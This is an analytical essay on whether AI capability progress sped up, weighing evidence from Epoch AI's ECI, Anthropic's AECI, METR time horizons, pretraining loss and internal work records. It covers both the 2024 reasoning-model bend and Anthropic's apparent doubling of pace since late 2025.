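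Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, as the earlier ten-step example suggests. Suppose a model's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate rises by the same 5 points on a one-step task, but from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task. Discrimination is measured in log odds, and in that unit the gain is 0.75 on the short task and 1.02 on the long one, so the long task has about 1.4 times the discrimination. Models that improve at a constant rate could then move slowly through the SWAA tasks and faster through the HCAST tasks, which would bend the trend where one set gives way to the other.

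Lewis has some evidence that one curve doesn't suit both sets. METR's fitted curves predict more success on short tasks than models achieve, and METR's original paper found a steeper trend for HCAST tasks alone. He also edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every short task it had failed. Its measured horizon fell by about 25%, when it should have risen, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

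On this account, test builders put single-step tests at the easy end and multi-step tests at the hard end, and the best models moved from the single-step tests to the multi-step ones in about 2024 on both measures. Lewis sums up the common distortion as "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". He treats WeirdML as a rough negative control because it is a single benchmark with low discrimination and an unchanged mixture of tests. Both his explanation and Epoch AI's predict its straight line, but the limited early data weakens the support for both.

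Lewis says his case is "far from conclusive", because he reasons backwards from a pattern that other causes could also produce. Discriminations might have risen while the index handled the change correctly. Or the older benchmarks might have low discriminations because most of the models tested are recent and score near the maximum on them. He chose the start of 2024 as the dividing line somewhat arbitrarily, and had to look up some of the release dates himself. He also doesn't calculate how large a bend the join would produce, which depends on how the difficulties of METR's tasks are spread. If they were evenly spaced, every step in ability would bring the same number of new tasks within reach, however steep the curves.

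The 25% mark also needs checking. On the older version of METR's suite, a GPT-3.5 model scored 21% and GPT-4 scored 36%, according to average scores published by Epoch AI. The best models had therefore passed 25% by March 2023, about a year before the acceleration. METR has since enlarged the suite, so 25% may not mark the same point in both versions.

Even an unproven artefact weakens the argument from agreement, because it makes a shared fault more likely. Earlier, a 5% chance of such a fault gave two agreeing measures a likelihood ratio of 11.1, which raises confidence in a real change from 50% to 92%. With a 30% chance, the ratio falls to 2.4 and confidence rises only to 71%. Anyone who finds Lewis's explanation plausible therefore needs another kind of evidence.

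### Evidence that the models changed

The most useful evidence comes from the months when companies were releasing both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each kind, using ECI data from September 2026. The record score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Epoch AI counted every model up to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven it named, and every later model as reasoning. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

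Two models released in the same months are tested on the same mixture of benchmarks, so a simple change of tests over time can't explain the gap between them. The closest pair comes from DeepSeek, which released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later, both built on the same pretrained model. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, a difference equal to about a year of non-reasoning progress. On METR's older suite, the horizon also rose, from 18 to 27 minutes, but that increase is well within the margins of error. It is also smaller than the ECI gain would suggest, since 6.6 points should correspond to a horizon about 2.5 times as long.

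That comparison makes it hard to argue that the models didn't change, but it doesn't address the part of Lewis's objection about breadth. If the ECI leans towards reasoning tests, a model trained to reason will gain more on it than on an index with a different mix of tests, and the size of the gap will depend on which tests Epoch AI included.

Progress without written-out reasoning has been much slower. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the length of task that models can complete without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. This horizon has doubled roughly once a year, while METR's has recently doubled every four months. This suggests that the extra speed comes from reasoning, although some of the difference may come from the use of different tasks.

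The timing fits less well. The ECI record for non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and by 11.1 in the following year. A single line at 6 points a year hides this change, which began before any company had released a reasoning model. Noise may explain part of the flat year, because GPT-4's March 2023 score of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the March score is too high, progress in 2023 looks slower than it was.

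METR's data show the same early rise. The longest horizon in the older suite went from 8.6 minutes for a GPT-4 model of November 2023 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. That autumn, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a longer horizon than o1-preview. Epoch AI concedes that its split isn't clean. Within a few months, developers also used more computation on each answer and much more reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and either change could have helped models that don't reason at length.

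*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes METR's speed-up to that reinforcement learning. Developers rapidly increased it until it took nearly as much computation as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If the acceleration stopped there, it would have been a one-time effect that moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The ECI has not slowed in that way so far. A straight line still fits the reasoning models' records up to June 2026, 21 months after the first of them.

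Epoch AI's newer data also correct a detail near the bend. The table behind the first finding lists one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, whose score of 132.3 made it one of the 17 records. The newer table lists two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7, so the first analysis probably gave the later version's score the earlier date. Without that entry, the previous record when OpenAI's o1-mini arrived in September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, and o1-mini's lead over the previous record grows from 4.1 points to 6.4. The correction makes the arrival of reasoning models look more like a jump and the spring of 2024 less like a turning point.

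### Replies to Lewis and the tests still to run

Epoch AI's September update doesn't discuss Lewis's objection. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* pointed out that the ECI and METR's time horizons correlate at 0.85. Lewis agreed that this supports some general sense in which one model is more capable than another. The correlation doesn't answer the argument about the artefact, because two measures that bend at the same place because of the same flaw would also correlate highly.

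Several analyses could separate the two accounts, and most of them need only existing data.

| Analysis | Result if the tests caused the bend | Result if the models caused it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the ECI on benchmarks with similar discriminations | The bend shrinks or disappears | The bend stays | Fewer benchmarks, so more noise |
| Fit time horizons to HCAST tasks alone | One straight, fast line | The bend stays | Early models solve few of these tasks |
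| Refit the ECI on benchmarks from before 2024 | The old pace continues | The bend stays | Models have saturated many of them |
| Run models from 2022 and 2023 on newer benchmarks | Progress was already fast | Progress was slow, then fast | Scores close to zero |

The refits can't just set all the discriminations equal, because benchmarks differ in steepness. Ignoring those differences would lead analysts to misinterpret the scores and might itself produce a bend. Analysts should instead pick benchmarks that span the whole range of difficulty and whose estimated discriminations are already close.

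If the bend disappears in a refit, the acceleration could still be real. Lewis didn't refit the ECI on earlier or later benchmarks because doing so would make sparse data even noisier, and noise can hide a real acceleration as easily as a false one. Analysts could check for this by simulating scores for models that really did speed up in 2024, using only the benchmarks in the reduced set, and counting how often the refit detects the change. A missing bend in the real data would count heavily against the acceleration if the refit detects the simulated one nine times in ten, but would count for little if it does so only three times in ten.

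When a reader asked for such tests, Lewis guessed that the acceleration would survive a different S-shaped curve, and would shrink only mildly if each model's score came from benchmarks older than the model. He said neither result would prove that the acceleration was real, but a bend that depended on the choice of curve would be much stronger evidence against it.

Progress at companies that lag behind could show, without refitting, whether the bend comes from the join in METR's suite or from a new training method. If the join causes it, each company's progress should speed up when its models reach the join, whatever the year, but if a new method causes it, progress should speed up when the company adopts the method, whatever its models' level. METR has tested too few of these companies' models from before the join to run this test.

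The easiest new experiment may be to run 2023 models on WeirdML. Anyone can still download Llama 2 and Falcon, for example, and their scores would lengthen the record from before the reasoning models. If the scores extend the same straight line backwards, progress on WeirdML was steady, and its disagreement with the other measures must come from its tight conditions or from those measures. If they show slow progress until 2024, WeirdML also shows the acceleration.

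## The acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025

The argument has reopened because Anthropic's models appear to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Early readings from two indices seemed to conflict on whether improvement had sped up, but both were based on the same scores.

### One set of scores and two trend lines

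In spring 2026, Todd noticed that Claude Mythos Preview looked ordinary on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and exceptional on Anthropic's, the AECI. Epoch AI hadn't published an ECI score for the model, but outsiders estimated about 161, which was on trend. On the AECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference between the indices, but the best guess was that Anthropic's contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Todd preferred to watch the AECI because those tasks matter more for whether AI can speed up AI research.

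A reader then pointed out that both readings used the same data. The technology writer Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the ECI scale to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models. The conversion added no information about Mythos and only changed whether people compared it with the whole industry's trend line or Anthropic's own.

A model's score can be on the industry's trend and ahead of its developer's own trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry record stands at 158 and rises by 14 points a year, while Anthropic's record stands at 155 and rises by 10. Two months later Anthropic releases a model that scores 161. The industry trend implies a score of 160.3 by then, so the model is on trend. Anthropic's own trend implies 156.7, so the model is about five months ahead of it. Todd noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and may simply have caught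 up.

Todd also reported an error in the AECI's scale. Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. If it also kept GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI does, it stretched a true gap of about 16 points to 20. Every score above 150 would then be too high, and a model that belonged at 160 would score about 162.5. Todd's estimate that Mythos had a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours was not independent evidence, because it came from the correlation between METR's horizons and the AECI.

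According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation, Anthropic built AECI by adapting Epoch AI's code for ECI. It fitted the code to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Having so few connecting scores could also produce a false break. If Anthropic ran its newest models on internal benchmarks that few older models had taken, an error in the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks would raise or lower all the newest models' scores together. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on its own index.

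### METR's estimate of the new pace

METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

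METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate based on the AECI was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean that the pace had barely changed. At the low end, the choice of method therefore matters more than the random error measured by the interval.

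A faster pace is hard to tell from a single jump. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and one large model lifts them by 9 points halfway through a year of monthly releases. A straight line fitted to that year's scores rises by about 28 points, although the pace before and after the jump was 15. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the apparent acceleration to a single jump, Mythos. The main evidence against this comes from Anthropic's recent unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that including them rules out a single jump as the explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

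dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year. dprkay took them to be other versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less evidence about the trend than two separately pretrained models would.

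When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its acceleration isn't real, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. In the second case, the other companies' earlier scores would overstate how fast the industry was improving, and 1.9 would be the better guide. The industry figure would also be lower if Anthropic had been catching up, because a company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while without moving the industry record.

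### What Anthropic redacted

Besides the AECI, METR based its case for an acceleration on data its staff saw about both stages of training, the speed-up that AI gives researchers, and what Anthropic expected of a future model. Anthropic withheld most of this data from publication, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that the AECI is the only measurement of the acceleration left in the public report. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

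METR says other evidence points the same way, but readers can't check how independent that evidence is. It would add little to the AECI if most of it came from internal benchmarks and forecasts built on them, but a lot if it included, say, a steady fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score. METR's judgment still counts as some evidence, because its staff saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They also admitted that they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the data.

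The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra explains sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves open whether the true figure is above or below 2.

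### One speed-up per company

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, splits the ECI record by company. In this analysis, the industry's 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models kept their old pace through 2024 and sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Anthropic's acceleration appears in the ordinary ECI, without internal models or internal benchmarks, though some readers doubted that anything new had happened at the company.

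Each company sped up once and then took the lead for a while, so the industry record has not sped up twice, to four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. Nobody credited the 2024 speedup to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

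One might expect a fault in benchmarks that both companies use to bend both curves at the same time. The curves bent on different dates, but whether that is evidence against such a fault depends on what would trigger it.

| Possible cause | When each company's curve should bend |
|---|---|
| Questions, graders or software changed in 2024 | Both in 2024 |
| The index stretches gains above a certain level | When the company's models reach that level |
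| The index favors models trained to reason | When the company adopts that training |
| Reasoning training really speeds up progress | When the company adopts that training |
| AI systems speed up research | When the company's AI systems become good enough |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress sped up at different dates. This counts most strongly against a change to the tests in 2024, which should have raised Anthropic's scores too. It also counts against a stretch in the index's scale. OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about a point apart on the ECI in autumn 2024, so the two companies' models passed through the same part of the scale at about the same time, but only OpenAI's progress sped up.

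Splitting the record by company can't rule out that the index favors reasoning models, which is the fault Lewis suspected in the 2024 data. Such a bias would produce breaks at the same dates as a real gain from reasoning training. Neither explanation easily fits the timing at Anthropic, which released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. Anthropic may have scaled up this kind of training only later, as nostalgebraist supposes.

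The gap between the two dates is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the 2024 break was 17 months wide, which implies a standard error of about five months. If each company's date were that uncertain and both had sped up on the same day, the estimated dates would be at least 13 months apart about one time in 13. A single company has fewer record models than the industry, so the errors could be larger. If they were 50% larger, a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in four. nostalgebraist also chose to split the data by company after seeing the curves, which makes a striking pattern easier to find.

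### Faster training methods or faster researchers

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation and thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR therefore partly agrees with nostalgebraist. A new way of training may have started the acceleration at Anthropic, and AI assistance may have kept it going.

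Cotra worked out how much help researchers would need for AI to double the pace. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, which make the same compute go further. Suppose compute supplies 40% of the old pace and better methods supply 60%. If the pace doubles while compute grows as before, better methods have to supply 160% of the old pace instead of 60%, so they must arrive about 2.7 times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows as before, the effect of labor enters as a square root:

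speed-up in labor = (speed-up in methods)² = 2.7² ≈ 7

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration, rising to perhaps 10 by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about 12. According to Todd, however, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in spring that AI made Anthropic's researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If so, AI assistance could explain little of the jump at Mythos, and it could explain the pace in October only if it had improved enormously in between. Employees' reports can't settle this, since an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

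Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that AI assistance should be speeding up OpenAI as well, because its models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI's published figures show its researchers using roughly ten times as many tokens as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled out. If compute limits the number of experiments, researchers may be choosing better ones instead of running more. A count of experiments would miss that improvement, but the figures still give no sign of a doubling.

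### Candidates for a second measure

The AECI can't confirm itself, so the case for a real acceleration depends on other measures.

| Measure | Models it covers | What it captures | Faults it could share with the AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | All companies' public models | Nearly the same ability | Fitting method, older scores, a lean towards easily checked tasks |
| METR's time horizon | All companies' public models | Software and research tasks, so partly the same | A lean towards easily checked tasks |
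| Pretraining loss | One company's models before later training | Prediction of text | Very few |
| Records of work inside companies | One company's models | Usefulness to its staff | Very few |
| Epoch AI's tests on its own work | Six recent models | Usefulness to a research group | Very few |

The ECI is the measure most similar to the AECI. A late-2025 break in the trend of Anthropic's public ECI scores makes it unlikely that a flaw in Anthropic's internal benchmarks, or favoritism towards them, explains the whole acceleration. It is only weak evidence against faults that both indices share. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the industry's record scores since September 2024, which is compatible with a break at Anthropic because the record can keep rising at a steady rate while one company catches up.

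### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training, so lower is better. It has no answer key, grader or token budget, and it can't improve because a model has learned to please a judge. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of the loss since GPT-3.5. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because the usual scaling laws imply that each further reduction takes more compute than the last and that progress should slow.

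A factor of seven in loss and a factor of 1.9 in the AECI are not comparable, because the scales differ. The AECI also reflects what happens after pretraining. Kaplan points out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes figures from Kaplan's article that show how much this omission matters.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
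| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o with the same loss. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. An analyst who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

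Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the loss through how they set up training or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies, not the levels. OpenAI's faster decline is good evidence that its pretraining research sped up in 2026, but it isn't a second measurement of the acceleration at Anthropic, which involved different models and began some months earlier.

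The loss is most useful for finding the cause. If reinforcement learning alone had sped up Anthropic's progress, its AECI scores would bend in late 2025 while its loss stayed on its old trend. If AI assistance were speeding up research generally, the loss should bend too, because researchers also use AI on pretraining. Kaplan has published Anthropic's curve, so outsiders can look for a bend. The absence of one would not rule out AI assistance, which may help with some kinds of research before others, but a clear bend would be hard to explain by a late switch to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss began improving faster more than a year after the company started releasing reasoning models, so at least its newer speed-up has a cause other than the switch to reinforcement learning.

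Kaplan's article is also relevant to Todd's suspicion that Mythos owed its jump to an unusually large amount of training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high. This supports METR's view that compute growth isn't the cause, although Kaplan is an Anthropic insider.

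### Time horizons on longer tasks

METR's updated measure, which includes much longer tasks, shows less acceleration than the AECI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The earlier estimate of the recent doubling time was about four months, so the pace has risen by about a tenth.

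Epoch AI's old rule of thumb, that five points on the ECI go with one doubling of the time horizon, allows a rough comparison. The AECI's old pace of about 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 3.9 months, close to what METR had measured. At the new pace of 29 points a year, the horizon should double about every two months. A doubling every 3.6 months corresponds to about 17 points a year, nearer the old pace than the new one.

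Three differences between the measures could explain much of this gap. METR's update covers public models from all companies, and the AECI estimate for all companies was only 1.4. The relation between points and doublings comes from older models and from the ECI, whose scale isn't quite the same. And if METR's figure describes a period longer than the past year, it averages the old pace with the new. Even so, the time horizon doesn't confirm that progress has doubled, because it shows a change in the same direction but a much smaller one.

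The doubling time seems fairly sound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in the human times that set each task's length, and it never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Since 10% is about the difference between 4 and 3.6 months, a change that small in the doubling time can't show an acceleration. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might distort the trend, which is that if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

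The update also covers work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse on judgment tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations or scoring philosophical arguments, than on coding. These results fit METR's decision to limit its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. They don't show whether progress on judgment tasks has also sped up, because that would require older models' scores on the same tasks.

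### Records of real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts each model's ECI score into a time horizon at 80% success and compares it with the horizon that the developer measured on its own staff's tasks. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmarks implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for real work was about 12 minutes.

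A gap of this kind is evidence about acceleration only if it changes. If real tasks were always 33 times as hard as benchmark tasks of the same length, both horizons would double at the same rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, benchmarks overstate how fast AI is becoming useful, and the bend in the AECI may be limited to the kind of task found in benchmarks.

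The internal figures have their own problems. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, and a small share of these can by itself produce a large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks that staff assign can't succeed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a missing file or a wrong request, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to a sixteenth of its 50% horizon. With 18% impossible tasks it falls to a fortieth, and with 20% no task is short enough for the model to reach 80%.

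As models improve, staff also give them harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate may stay level. The measured horizon should partly correct for this because it accounts for task length, but it can't correct for vagueness. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks on each new model would avoid the problem, but those tasks would then be another benchmark.

Naam's data contain almost nothing about Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI and has mostly released data about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled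 what individual researchers get done. An increase of more than double is compatible with the factor of 4 to 9 that Cotra's calculation needs, but also with a much smaller one.

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified internal coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This looks like a sudden improvement in real work starting in late 2025. However, there is no published trend from before those six months, and Anthropic chose both the tasks and when to publish, days after filing to go public. METR found in March that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, so pass rates can rise more than the amount of usable work.

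In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they are roughly level on the ECI.

Rescaling could not remove this 17-point difference. The difference fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals' models. If so, comparisons between companies on an index understate Anthropic's position, and its acceleration relative to its own past is more reliable. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models and one organisation's tasks. Epoch AI's staff may also value habits that other employers wouldn't.

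Epoch AI's test can't yet show whether Anthropic sped up, because it has no results from before the break. Blind grading of Anthropic's models from early 2025 and early 2026 on the same tasks would provide them. If usefulness at real work also rose about twice as fast after October 2025, that would support the AECI much more strongly than another index could.
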